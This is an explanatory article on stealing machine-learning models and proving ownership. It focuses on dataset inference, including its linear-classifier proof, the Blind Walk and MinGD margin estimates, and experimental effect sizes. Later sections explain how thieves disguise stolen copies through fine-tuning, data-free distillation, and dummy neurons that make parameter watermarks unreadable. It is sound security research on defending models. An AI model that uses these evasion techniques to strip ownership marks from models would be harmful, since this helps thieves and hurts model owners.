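# Stolen copies of machine learning models and the limits of dataset inference as proof of theft

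## Ways to steal a model and ways to prove it

A trained machine learning model is, in practice, a file of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to any input. Finding these numbers can take a large dataset, scarce expertise and a lot of computing, whereas copying the file costs almost nothing. Owners of valuable models therefore need to know whether they could prove that somebody else holds an exact copy, and whether a thief could prevent the proof.

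Ownership verification is any procedure meant to show that a suspect model derives from the owner's model or data. One such procedure, dataset inference, checks whether the suspect model treats the owner's private training data differently from other data. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed that a thief can defeat this check by training the stolen model in a particular way. They added that this evasion method does not carry over directly to a thief who holds an exact copy, though it would work if that thief also had enough data to train a new model. How well this limit protects the owner of a copied model depends on what data such thieves can get and what else they can do to the copy.

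Besides the owner and the thief, two other parties matter. An honest independent developer may have built a similar model without using the owner's model or data, and a sound test must not flag that model as stolen. The verifier runs the test. In Szyller and colleagues' experiments the verifier is the owner, but in a legal dispute it could be a judge or a court-appointed expert. Declaring an independent model stolen is a false positive, and failing to detect a stolen one is a false negative. The owner may also be dishonest. In the talk *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, Asokan, one of Szyller's co-authors, distinguishes the malicious suspect, who tries to evade the test, from the malicious accuser, who tries to frame an independent developer. Research has so far concentrated on the suspect.

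### What the thief has afterwards

Maini and colleagues, who introduced dataset inference in 2021, considered thieves who take a model's training data, its answers to queries, or its parameters. Each kind of thief ends up with something quite different.

Someone who steals the training data must still pay to train a model, but can freely choose its design and training method.

In model extraction, or black-box theft, the thief queries the model through its public interface, records the answers and trains an imitation on them, all without access to the owner's files. This is a form of distillation, the training of a new model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) explains that distillation also has a legitimate use, which is to compress large models into ones that are cheaper to run.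 The survey covers more than 100 papers on model stealing and defences against it, and in the vast majority of the attack papers the attacker trains a substitute of this kind. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six China-based firms had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The thief ends up with a store of queries and answers, and with an imitation whose parameters are not the owner's.

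White-box theft gives the thief the model's parameters. The exact copy performs as well as the original immediately, without a training run, and no one can limit the number of queries. The thief may lack the original training data, however, and many ways of changing a model need examples to train on. Fine-tuning, for instance, continues the training of an existing model on different data, usually in smaller steps. Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023) point out in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* that owners can use fine-tuning to insert a mark of ownership and thieves can use it to remove one.

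### How exact copies get out

Researchers have studied model theft most closely in mobile apps. Developers store models on the phone so that an app works offline and keeps personal data local, but every installation puts a copy of the model file outside their control. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI on mobile devices, describes how an attacker can recover the whole model by taking the app apart or by reading the phone's memory while the model runs.

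Apps often fail to protect their machine learning models. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a study of how to decompile such models, cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that 41% of apps using machine learning did nothing to protect their models, and that 66% of the protected ones still allowed extraction. Together, these figures mean that models could be extracted from about four in five of the apps. *NeuroDeX* also mentions DeMistify, a tool that extracts models from apps automatically and got 82.73% of them to run. These figures measure what researchers could extract, not how often thieves do the same, which is harder to count.

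A second way to steal a model is to abuse a limited release. In 2023 Meta meant to give the parameters of its language model LLaMA only to vetted researchers, under a noncommercial licence. A user of the message board 4chan uploaded them for anyone to download, and within days developers had the model running on consumer laptops. A licensee can also break the terms less publicly. Lederer and colleagues describe an attacker who obtains a model legally and then resells access to it through their own service.

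The most recent case involves Fireworks AI, a Californian firm that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers and suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the first, intruders used internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of these accounts. A Chinese account by 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes these as fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights (another word for parameters). The other breach went through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines, and it also exposed datasets, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The attackers seem to have wanted access tokens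 to resell, so they may have taken the parameters only incidentally. The models were unfinished, which makes this an imperfect example of an exact copy, but it shows that data and parameters can be stolen together. A thief who took both from one customer would have a copy of the model and some of the material for retraining it.

Insiders are an obvious risk, but the public cases provide less evidence about the theft of parameters. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former researcher, alleging that the researcher stole trade secrets about its Grok model to take to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). The material at issue includes xAI's entire source code base, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. Source code is the program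 that builds and runs a model, and it does not include the parameters.

### From prevention to proof

Asokan lists the usual measures against outright copying. An owner can keep the model on a firewalled cloud server, run it inside a trusted execution environment (an area of a processor that the rest of the device cannot read), or compute with the model in encrypted form. None of these stops extraction, because a customer who can query the model can collect its answers, and Asokan judges that current attempts to detect or slow extraction are ineffective. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 studies, notes that many researchers have also found ways around the isolation that trusted execution environments provide on phones and similar devices.

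Owners therefore turn to deterrence. As Szyller and colleagues put it, they concede that the model will eventually get stolen and rely on being able to demonstrate the theft afterwards. Lederer and colleagues observe that the burden of proof generally lies with the rights holder, which gives owners a further reason to prepare such evidence. They also call ownership verification a weak form of protection. The owner has to know of the misuse, or at least suspect it, and needs some kind of access to the suspect model, so a thief who uses a copy in private is unlikely to be caught.

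### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a signal that the owner deliberately puts into a model. In one early design, which Asokan outlines, the owner picks some out-of-distribution inputs (data of a different kind from what the model is meant to handle), gives them wrong labels and trains the model to memorise them alongside its ordinary data. An independent model is unlikely to give the same wrong answers, so a verifier who gets many of them from a suspect model declares it stolen. This watermark does not survive extraction. *DeepTracer* (2025) presents one that is meant to pass into an extracted copy along with the skill the thief wants. Other watermarks are strings of bits written directly into the parameters, and a verifier needs full access to the suspect model to read them, as *WGLE* (2025) explains.

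A fingerprint is a property that the model already has and that models derived from it are likely to keep. The owner has to find it but does not have to insert anything. For example, *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) uses prompts for which an image generator returns abnormally similar pictures whatever random seed it starts from. The verifier then checks whether the suspect model does the same.

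Dataset inference is also a fingerprinting method, and it uses the classifier's decision boundary, which is the set of points where the predicted class changes. The distance from an input to that boundary is the prediction margin. The larger a photograph's margin, the more noise it takes to change its label.

Small margins also allow adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. In a well-known demonstration that Asokan reproduces, adding a faint, carefully computed pattern to a picture of a school bus makes a classifier label it an ostrich. In adversarial training, developers train a model on such inputs with their correct labels so that small changes no longer alter its answer. When this training starts from an existing model's parameters instead of from scratch, it is called adversarial fine-tuning. Developers use it to make models more reliable, but it also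 shifts the margins that dataset inference measures.

Szyller and colleagues cite 2022 work by Lukas and colleagues, which found that an attacker could remove existing watermarks without making the model much less useful. An owner also cannot add a watermark to a model that has already leaked, as *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out. *THEMIS* (2025) offers a way to watermark models already deployed in mobile apps, but a copy taken before the marking stays unmarked.

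Fingerprints do not affect the model's performance and can still be used after a leak, so they are the natural choice for an owner who did not prepare for one. Their weakness is that they can implicate an honest developer, since two models that separate teams train for the same task may resemble each other. *WGLE* argues that judging ownership by similarity leaves too much room for coincidental matches.

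Terminology varies between authors. Lederer and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for marks that identify which customer passed a model on, while *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) counts watermarks as "invasive" fingerprints, as opposed to "intrinsic" ones, which need no intervention. Under either naming, a signal added to a model is distinct from a property already present in it.

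### The thief's access and the verifier's access

"White-box" and "black-box" cause more serious confusion because they can describe either the thief's access to the owner's model or the verifier's access to the suspect model. Szyller and colleagues use "white-box" in both senses in the same paper. They call the theft of an exact copy a white-box attack. They also describe two ways of estimating prediction margins for dataset inference, and call one of them, MinGD, a white-box approach because the verifier needs access to the suspect model's internals to run it. The other, Blind Walk, needs only queries. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* states that it uses the terms only for the verifier's access.

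The thief's access to the original model and the investigator's access to the suspected copy vary independently. Someone who copied the original's parameters may let outsiders only send queries to the copy, and a court may give investigators access to the internals of an imitation that was built using only the original's answers.

| | White-box verification: the verifier can inspect the suspect's parameters | Black-box verification: the verifier can only send queries |
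|---|---|---|
| **White-box theft:** the thief has an exact copy | A rival's app contains a model file lifted from the owner's app. An expert opens the file and reads out the string of bits that the owner had written into the parameters, the type of watermark that *WGLE* describes. | The thief runs the copied model on a server and sells its answers. The owner adds growing amounts of noise to private training images and records when the answers change, using Blind Walk. |
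| **Black-box theft:** the thief has an imitation trained on answers | A court orders the maker of the imitation to disclose its parameters. An expert uses them to estimate how far the owner's private training examples lie from the decision boundary, using MinGD. | The imitation is available only as an online service. The owner sends it the secret inputs of a *DeepTracer* watermark and declares it stolen if the success rate exceeds a threshold of 20%. |

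White-box verification is almost trivial when the stolen model is an exact copy. The two files contain the same parameters, so the remaining dispute is over who had them first, which a secure timestamp can help settle. Querying the two models would work nearly as well, because identical parameters give identical answers apart from any deliberate randomness. A thief who expects a test therefore has good reason to change the copy.

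But verifiers can seldom inspect a suspect model's files. Lederer and colleagues consider white-box access often unrealistic, and *WGLE* reports that research on watermarks in the parameters has dwindled because these watermarks require such access. The xAI suit raises a similar difficulty over source code. Beck Reed Riden argues that it may be impossible to establish whether stolen code contributed to a rival's model without deep access to the defendant's systems, training data and weights. An owner may well need evidence from queries before a court will order such access. The hard case for the owner is therefore one in which the thief copies the model exactly, alters the copy and offers it only through an interface.

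## How dataset inference tests a suspect model

The owner of a model usually has private training data that neither a thief nor an honest competitor has. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot built dataset inference on this advantage in *Dataset Inference* (2021). They argue that every stolen model contains information from the owner's training set, however the thief obtained the model, because this information is what makes the model worth stealing. The test therefore looks for a trace of the private data in the suspect model's behaviour.

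### The trace that training leaves

A classifier learns by adjusting its parameters until it labels its training examples correctly, preferably by some margin. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) explain in *Is this model mine?*, a blog post about the method, that training pushes the boundaries of the wrong classes away from each training point. If a photograph of a cat is in the training set, the regions the model labels "dog" or "horse" move away from it. A similar photograph outside the training set doesn't have this effect, and the boundary may pass much closer to it.

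*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) supports this account with measurements of how much an image has to change before a classifier changes its label. One of the classifiers was trained on images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It was heavily overfitted, meaning it had memorised its training images and did much worse on others. Its training images needed an average change of 1.0755, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered pixel values, while other images needed only 0.1102.

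The difference is smaller in models that overfit less. The same study also estimated a lower bound on each image's distance to the boundary, for six models on each of four datasets. The average bound was larger for training images in 23 of the 24 comparisons, but sometimes only slightly. For one CIFAR-10 model, it was 0.1036 compared with 0.1032.

Owners also need to know whether a stolen copy has the trace. An exact copy has the same boundary as the original, so it has the full trace until the thief alters it. An imitation is less certain to have it. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* includes imitations trained on the target model's answers to a separate set of images. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the target's training images lay further from the imitations' boundaries than other images did, although the imitations were trained on neither group.

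A single image rarely provides good evidence. Some photographs are easy to classify and lie far from the boundary whether or not the model trained on them, and others are ambiguous and lie close to it. These differences can easily hide the effect of training. Averaging over many images largely cancels them out and leaves the effect of training.

### A proof for a linear classifier

Maini and colleagues prove that the effect exists in a very simple classifier. They adapt an artificial task from Nagarajan and Kolter's *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input x in two parts:

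x₁ = y·u

x₂ ~ N(0, σ²I), in D dimensions

The first part, x₁, is the signal. It is a fixed list of numbers, u, with its sign flipped when the label is −1, so x₁ alone identifies the class. The second part is noise, made up of D numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², and is unrelated to the label. In a photograph of a cat, the signal would correspond to the cat's shape and the noise to incidental details such as the pattern of the carpet.

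The classifier computes

f(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

and answers +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. (The dot between two lists of numbers means that one multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products.) The weights w₁ and w₂ start at zero. Training goes through the m examples once, and for each example it adds y·x₁ to w₁ and y·x₂ to w₂, which is the adjustment that raises y·f(x) fastest. Because y·x₁ = y·y·u = u for every example, the final weights are

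w₁ = m·u

w₂ = Σ y·x₂, summed over the m training examples

The signal has thus accumulated in w₁, the part that is useful for classification. The other part, w₂, is a sum of random noise that does not help with classification, but every training example contributes to it, which is how the model retains information about its training set.

For the theory, Maini and colleagues use y·f(x) as the prediction margin. It is positive when the classifier is right, and it grows with the distance from the boundary. Inserting the weights gives

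y·f(x) = m‖u‖² + y·(w₂·x₂)

where ‖u‖² is u·u. The first term, which can be called c, is the same for every input, so any difference between training and unseen examples has to come from the second.

For an unseen example, the noise x₂ is independent of w₂ and averages zero, so the second term also averages zero and the expected margin is c. For a training example, w₂ includes that example's own noise, and multiplying the noise by itself gives a sum of D squares. Each square has an expected value of σ², so together they add Dσ². The contributions of the other m − 1 examples still average zero. The expected margin is therefore c + Dσ², which is Dσ² larger than for an unseen example.

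It is less clear how far this proof applies to deep networks. Nagarajan and Kolter designed the task to show that a common type of mathematical argument cannot explain why classifiers do well on new data, and in their version D is much larger than m. They conjecture that deep networks also combine a simple pattern, which handles most new inputs, with many small fluctuations specific to the training set. If they are right, the linear classifier is a reasonable simplification of a deep network. Maini and colleagues add that larger models tend to memorise more, which should make the test easier. Both are arguments by analogy, and the proof covers only the linear case.

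### Judging one example and judging many

Membership inference uses the same trace to try to decide whether a single example was in the training data. Researchers mostly study it as an attack on privacy. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on the records of cancer patients. Anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person has cancer. The attacker does not know which records the model trained on and has to judge each one separately. In dataset inference, the owner knows which examples were in the training set and can combine the evidence from many of them.

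The linear classifier shows how much this helps. Maini and colleagues consider a training set of m = 50,000 examples with D = 900 noise dimensions, which they compare roughly to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. If σ = 1, the gap between the expected margins is 900. But the margin of an individual example has a standard deviation of σ²√(mD), or about 6,700, because w₂ contains the noise of all 50,000 examples. The gap is therefore only about 13% of a standard deviation.

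According to their theorem, membership inference succeeds with probability

1 − Φ(−√(D/2m))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. This approaches 0.5, the success rate of a coin flip, as the training set grows. For the example, the paper gives a probability of 0.526, although the formula yields 0.538. The formula describes a slightly easier task, in which the attacker sees one training example and one unseen example and has to say which is which. An attacker who judges a single example, with a threshold halfway between the two expected margins, succeeds with probability 0.527, which is close to the printed figure. Either way, the attacker does little better than chance.

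Membership inference against real networks has a similar weakness. A simple baseline, which Choquette-Choo and colleagues call the gap attack, is to guess that an example was in the training data if the model classifies it correctly. Its success rate is one half plus half the difference between the model's accuracy on training data and on new data. If the model is 100% accurate on its training data and 90% accurate on new data, the success rate is 55%. More refined attacks do better, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that all the attacks they compared became less accurate as the training set grew.

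Dataset inference compares averages instead. Suppose that the owner measures the margins of all m private examples and of m unseen ones, and subtracts the second average from the first. The expected difference is still Dσ² for a model trained on the private data, and it is zero for an independent model. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the difference to σ²√(2D), which is about 42 in the example. If the owner puts the threshold halfway, at 450, a wrong decision requires a deviation of more than ten standard deviations. The probability of a correct decision is

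1 − Φ(−√D/(2√2))

and for D = 900 the chance of an error is about 10⁻²⁶.

This formula does not include the size of the training set. A larger training set weakens each example's trace relative to the noise, but it gives the owner more examples to average, and in the linear classifier these effects cancel. Maini and colleagues conclude that dataset inference, unlike membership inference, does not depend on overfitting.

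The formula assumes, however, that the owner uses all m training examples in the test. This is easy to overlook because Maini and colleagues use the letter m for the size of the training set in the theory and for the number of private samples revealed in the experiments. Szyller and colleagues repeat the calculation for an owner who reveals only k private samples. The probability of flagging an independent linear model is then

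1 − Φ(√(kD)/(2√(2m)))

With k = m this gives the same tiny error as before, but with 50 of the 50,000 samples the error is 0.37. Szyller and colleagues develop this weakness into a wider criticism of the test. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, however, fewer than 60 private images were enough to identify most stolen networks at a significance level of 1%. The linear theory therefore explains why there is a gap and why averaging helps, but not why so few images were enough. Each image must leave a considerably stronger trace in those networks than in the linear example.

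### Measuring distances in a deep network

The quantity y·f(x) is convenient in a proof but unsuitable for comparing real models, because it depends on the scale of the weights. For example, a linear classifier whose weight vector has length ‖w‖ = 4 might give an output of 6 for some input. As Choquette-Choo and colleagues explain, the distance from an input to a linear boundary is the output divided by ‖w‖, which is 1.5 here. Doubling all the weights raises the output to 12 and the length to 8, so the distance is still 1.5. The boundary has not moved, because the output is still zero at the same points.

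Deep networks behave similarly. *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) considers networks that replace negative numbers with zero between layers of weights. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant *a* multiplies the output by *a* to the power of the number of layers but changes no classifications. The holder of an exact copy could therefore make y·f(x) as large or as small as they liked without any training data, so a test that compared it with a fixed threshold would offer no protection.

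Rescaling does not affect how much an image must change before the model gives it another label. This distance in input space depends only on where the labels change, and rescaling changes no labels. The distance must be measured on the image, not at the hidden layers. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) points out that multiplying one layer by a constant and dividing the next by the same constant changes distances at the hidden layers without affecting any classification.

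Computing the exact distance from an image to the boundary of a deep network is not feasible, so Maini and colleagues use two approximations.

Maini and colleagues imagine MinGD, the white-box method, being used in a dispute where both parties give a neutral arbitrator, such as a court, access to their models. Given an image and a target class, MinGD looks for the smallest change to the image that makes the model choose that class. The verifier uses the model's parameters to calculate a gradient, which shows how to alter each pixel to move the image towards the target class most quickly. MinGD changes the image in small steps, recalculating the gradient each time, and stops when the label changes or after 500 steps.

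The verifier repeats this search for ten classes and measures each change in three ways: the largest change to any one pixel value (written ℓ∞), the straight-line distance between the original and changed images (ℓ2), and the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1). This produces 30 numbers for each image. If the model distinguishes 100 classes, the verifier uses only the ten to which the model assigns the highest probabilities for that image.

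Blind Walk, the black-box method, needs no more than the label in reply to each query. The procedure for one image is as follows:

1. Choose a random direction, which for an image means a random pattern of small changes to the pixels.
2. Add this pattern to the image, query the suspect model, and keep adding the same pattern until the label changes.
3. Record the distance between the original image and the altered one.
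4. Repeat with other random directions.

Some directions lead away from the boundary, so the verifier stops a walk that hasn't reached it after 50 steps. The method therefore cannot distinguish between margins too large to cross in 50 steps. Maini and colleagues take ten directions from each of three kinds of random noise (uniform, Gaussian and Laplace) and measure the distances with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 respectively, which again gives 30 numbers per image. When Szyller and colleagues ran Blind Walk with these settings, the added noise averaged 0.12 under ℓ∞, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. This is about 31 of the 255 increments between black and full brightness.

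Some more careful searches than Blind Walk also work with labels alone. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* tested one that starts from an image with the wrong label and moves along the boundary towards the original. Its results kept improving up to about 2,500 queries per image, compared with the few hundred that Blind Walk uses.

In most of Maini and colleagues' experiments, Blind Walk separated stolen models from independent ones more clearly than MinGD did, even though MinGD uses more information and finds closer points on the boundary. They suspect that adversarial examples explain this. Even a training image that lies far from the boundary in most directions has a few small "pits" nearby, where a carefully computed change produces a wrong label. MinGD is designed to find the nearest pit, while random walks mostly miss the pits and so better measure the average margin, which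 is what training increases. They also mention that gradient searches can be numerically unstable.

This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. In Choquette-Choo and colleagues' work on membership inference, random noise nearly matched a careful search for the nearest boundary but did not outperform it. Blind Walk's advantage may therefore depend on the models involved or on how the later steps use the distances.

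### From distances to a verdict

The 30 distances for an image make up its embedding, which summarises how the model behaves around that image. To reduce each embedding to a single score, the owner trains a very small two-layer model, which Maini and colleagues call the confidence regressor. The owner measures embeddings for private and public images on their own model, because they know which images were in its training set. The regressor learns to give low scores to private images and high scores to public ones.

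The verifier then measures embeddings on the suspect model and feeds them into the same regressor. The regressor's scores are informative only if training images leave similar patterns of distances in both models. An exact copy produces identical distances, because it gives the same label as the original at every step of every walk. If the thief has altered the copy, the regressor has to detect the pattern in a model it was not trained on. In their blog post, Maini and colleagues suggest that owners could make the procedure more robust by also training the regressor on the kinds of model that different thieves might produce.

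The last step is a statistical test of whether the private images score lower than the public ones. The verifier takes equal numbers of private and public images and subtracts the average private score from the average public score to get the effect size, Δμ. Δμ should be well above zero for a stolen model and around zero or below for an independent one. The verifier then applies a one-sided t-test, which compares this difference with the variation within each group. A given difference is more statistically significant when the scores in each group lie close together or the groups are large.

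The test starts from the null hypothesis that private images do not score lower than public ones on average. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The verifier chooses a significance level α, such as 1%, before the test. If the p-value is below α, the verifier rejects the null hypothesis and declares the model stolen. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. The procedure never declares a model independent, because a trace may be too faint to detect in the samples used.

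Maini and colleagues build caution into their formal definition of dataset inference. The owner may reveal at most a fixed number of private samples, and must either prove, with a false positive rate below α, that private knowledge went into the suspect model or return an inconclusive result. They consider false positives especially harmful because a claim of ownership will probably lead to legal action. To make their results depend less on which images they drew, they run each test 100 times on random samples and combine the p-values into one.

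The sources score images in opposite directions. In the paper, private images get the lower scores. In the blog post and the slides for Maini, Yaghini and Papernot's talk *Dataset Inference*, the null hypothesis is that unseen images score at least as high as training images, so a stolen model should give training images the higher scores. Either direction leads to the same outcome as long as the verifier uses it throughout.

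A second discrepancy is that the blog post describes the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. This common misreading could matter more in court, because it would turn a p-value of 1% into a 99% probability of theft. The probability of theft also depends on other evidence, such as whether the suspect ever had access to the model. If an owner tested a thousand unrelated models at a significance level of 1%, the test would flag about ten as stolen by chance.

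Even that error rate holds only if an independent model would perform similarly on the private and public images. Suppose the owner took the private photographs with a better camera than the public ones. The private photographs might then be easier for any model to classify, including one whose developer had never seen them, and the t-test would detect the difference without identifying its cause.

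Blind Walk needs a manageable number of queries. Maini and colleagues report fewer than 30,000 for 100 images, or fewer than 300 per image. If each image gets all 30 walks, the average walk ends within ten steps. For most kinds of theft they studied, ten walks per image would have been enough to reach a p-value of 0.01, which would cut queries by about two thirds.

Privacy is a harder constraint, because the verifier reveals every private image it sends to a suspect's server. Maini and colleagues found that a new image usually adds more evidence than further walks from an old one, so the most efficient way to strengthen the test also reveals the most data. Szyller and colleagues point to healthcare and insurance, where data protection laws require companies to disclose as little as possible. They mention oblivious inference as a possible solution, a cryptographic technique that would let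 the owner query the model without revealing the images. However, it only works if the suspect also installs the necessary software, and a thief has little reason to do so.

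## What the test finds when the suspect is a stolen copy

Dataset inference should detect theft most easily when the thief copies the owner's parameters and uses them unchanged. Maini and colleagues tested this case in 2021, along with two ways a thief might disguise the model. They had in mind insiders who take a model with them and companies that sell access to a model licensed only for academic use. Such a thief has the owner's parameters but not the training data.

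### The 2021 experiments

Maini and colleagues trained the owner's model, a large image classifier with the WideResNet-28-10 architecture, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They repeated the experiment with CIFAR-100, which is the same size but has 100 classes instead of ten. The suspects were an unmodified copy, a fine-tuned copy, a model distilled from the copy without any real data, and an independent model as a control.

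To fine-tune the copy, the thief ran the owner's model on 500,000 unlabelled images and used its predictions as labels. The thief then trained all of the copy's layers on these images for five epochs (passes through the data), without adversarial examples.

In data-free distillation, a program generates artificial images on which the student and the owner's model disagree as much as possible, and the student learns to match the owner's model on them. Maini and colleagues chose this attack to challenge their test. The student never sees a real photograph, so it has less chance to learn features of the private ones.

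The table gives the effect size for each suspect, with the p-value in brackets. Each test used ten private and ten public images.

| Suspect | CIFAR-10, Blind Walk | CIFAR-10, MinGD | CIFAR-100, Blind Walk | CIFAR-100, MinGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified copy | 1.823 (10⁻⁴²) | 0.838 (10⁻⁴) | 1.967 (10⁻⁴⁴) | 1.219 (10⁻¹⁶) |
| Fine-tuned copy | 1.839 (10⁻²⁷) | 0.832 (10⁻⁵) | 1.423 (10⁻¹⁰) | 1.047 (10⁻⁷) |
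| Model distilled without data | 0.406 (10⁻²) | 0.371 (10⁻²) | 0.405 (10⁻²) | 0.466 (10⁻²) |
| Independent model | −0.397 (0.675) | 0.103 (1) | −1.793 (1) | −0.242 (0.545) |

The confidence regressor uses the tanh function, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. If tanh produces the final scores, which would fit the reported values, the largest possible effect size is 2. The unmodified copies came close to that under Blind Walk. Fine-tuning made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and reduced the effect by about 28% on CIFAR-100. The distilled models gave much weaker evidence, though still enough for a p-value of about 1%.

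The p-values look more decisive than they are. Each combines 100 tests on random samples of ten private images, so it probably reflects many more than ten images. An owner who revealed only ten would get a single sample. Maini and colleagues also combine the tests with the harmonic mean, which small values dominate. If 99 samples gave a p-value of 0.5 and one gave 10⁻⁶, the harmonic mean would be about 10⁻⁴. A combined value of 10⁻⁴² therefore reflects the most favourable samples rather than a typical one, so the effect sizes are a better guide to the strength of the trace.

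The control, an independent model, should give an effect size around zero, but on CIFAR-100 Blind Walk gave −1.793. The model responded to the public images much as a stolen model responds to the private ones. The test is one-sided and does not count effects in this direction, so it did not flag the model as stolen. The result still shows that something other than theft can produce a difference almost as large as the one for an exact copy.

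Maini and colleagues also tested an unmodified copy of a classifier for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and found an effect size of 1.868. They did not fine-tune or distil that model. On SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs, the effect size was 0.950 for the unmodified copy, 0.581 after fine-tuning and 0.512 after data-free distillation.

### Query access was enough

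Blind Walk, which needs only the suspect's labels, gave a much larger effect than MinGD for both the unmodified and the fine-tuned copies. This fits Maini and colleagues' suggestion that nearby adversarial examples distort MinGD's measurements.

Blind Walk gave a larger effect than MinGD for every suspect that had inherited the owner's parameters or trained on the owner's data. On CIFAR-100, though, MinGD did better on all three imitations that had trained without the private data (the distilled model in the table and two models made by extraction). With Blind Walk, the extracted models had effects of only 0.107 and 0.184 and p-values of about 0.1, so ten images were not enough to identify them. But an owner who suspects an exact copy seems to lose nothing by having only query access.

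### What the fine-tuning thief had to work with

The fine-tuning thief had no private data but had 500,000 other images, ten times as many as the owner's training set contained. Carmon and colleagues had selected these images from the larger TinyImages collection for their 2019 paper *Unlabeled data improves adversarial robustness*, choosing those closest to CIFAR-10. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a thief uses plenty of suitable images for ordinary training. A thief could also have used them for adversarial training, which acts directly on the margins that the test measures.

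The fine-tuning was also a mild challenge because its labels were the owner's predictions, which the copy already gave before the training began. With few mistakes to correct, the training was unlikely to move the boundary far. A thief who fine-tuned the copy on correct labels, or for a somewhat different task, would probably change it more.

Maini and colleagues accept that dataset inference is less likely to succeed if a thief fine-tunes the stolen copy on a different dataset. They regard this as desirable, because the thief then has to sacrifice more to disguise the copy. Part of the sacrifice is accuracy, since networks tend to get worse at old tasks when they train on new data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Whether the sacrifice is enough to deter a thief depends on the data and computing power available, which the 2021 experiments did not vary for this attack.

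*MOVE* (2022), which proposes a competing verification method, reports a later test of dataset inference on CIFAR-10 in which the thief fine-tuned the copy on less suitable images, 500,000 TinyImages picked at random. With 100 images per test and only query access, the p-value was about 10⁻³⁹ for the unmodified copy, 10⁻⁶ for the fine-tuned copy and 10⁻⁵ for a model distilled without data. All three count as detections, and the result for the fine-tuned copy shows that the trace can survive training on loosely related images.

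But dataset inference also flagged the independent model in that experiment, with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁸. It could hardly distinguish that model from an exact copy, and it produced stronger evidence against the independent model than against the fine-tuned stolen copy. A tiny p-value is therefore evidence of theft only if the test reliably avoids flagging independent models.

None of the three watermarks in the comparison flagged the independent model, but they could miss stolen copies. One of them, which uses a small white square to trigger a chosen answer, identified the unmodified copy with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰ but missed the fine-tuned copy at the usual thresholds (p = 0.08).

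### Why not just compare the parameters?

A verifier who can open the suspect model's files can compare the parameters directly, without using private photographs. Small changes to the parameters don't necessarily prevent this, and designers generally build parameter watermarks to withstand fine-tuning and pruning, which removes a network's less important connections.

A thief can, however, make a model's parameters look different without changing its answers. In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) do this by adding what they call dummy neurons, which change a network's structure but not its output.

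A neuron computes a number from the outputs of the previous layer and passes it to the next layer, multiplied by an outgoing weight. Suppose that a neuron computes *a* and has an outgoing weight of 6, so that the next layer receives 6*a*. Someone could replace it with two neurons that both compute *a*, with outgoing weights of 2 and 4. The next layer then receives

2*a* + 4*a* = 6*a*

which is the same as before, whatever the input. It is also possible to add a group of identical neurons whose outgoing weights sum to zero, so that their contributions cancel. The order of the neurons within a layer does not matter to the output, so the additions can go anywhere.

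These changes disable a watermark because the verifier looks for it in a particular place. In an early scheme by Uchida and colleagues, the verifier takes the weights of one layer, averages them into a list, multiplies the list by a secret matrix and reads the signs of the results as bits. Extra neurons make the list too long for the matrix, so the calculation cannot run. Yan and colleagues tried to restore verification by removing the neurons with the smallest weights until the list had the right length, but the bits were still almost random.

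In tests of nine published watermarking schemes on models that classify, generate or describe images, increasing the number of neurons by less than 5% was enough in most cases to make the watermark unreadable. The models performed exactly as before. The classifier with Uchida and colleagues' watermark, for example, kept its accuracy of 91.55%. The thief needed no data, training or knowledge of the watermark. One scheme, which stores a QR code in the pattern of a network's connections, would have resisted the attack better if its designers had provided for layers of unexpected size.

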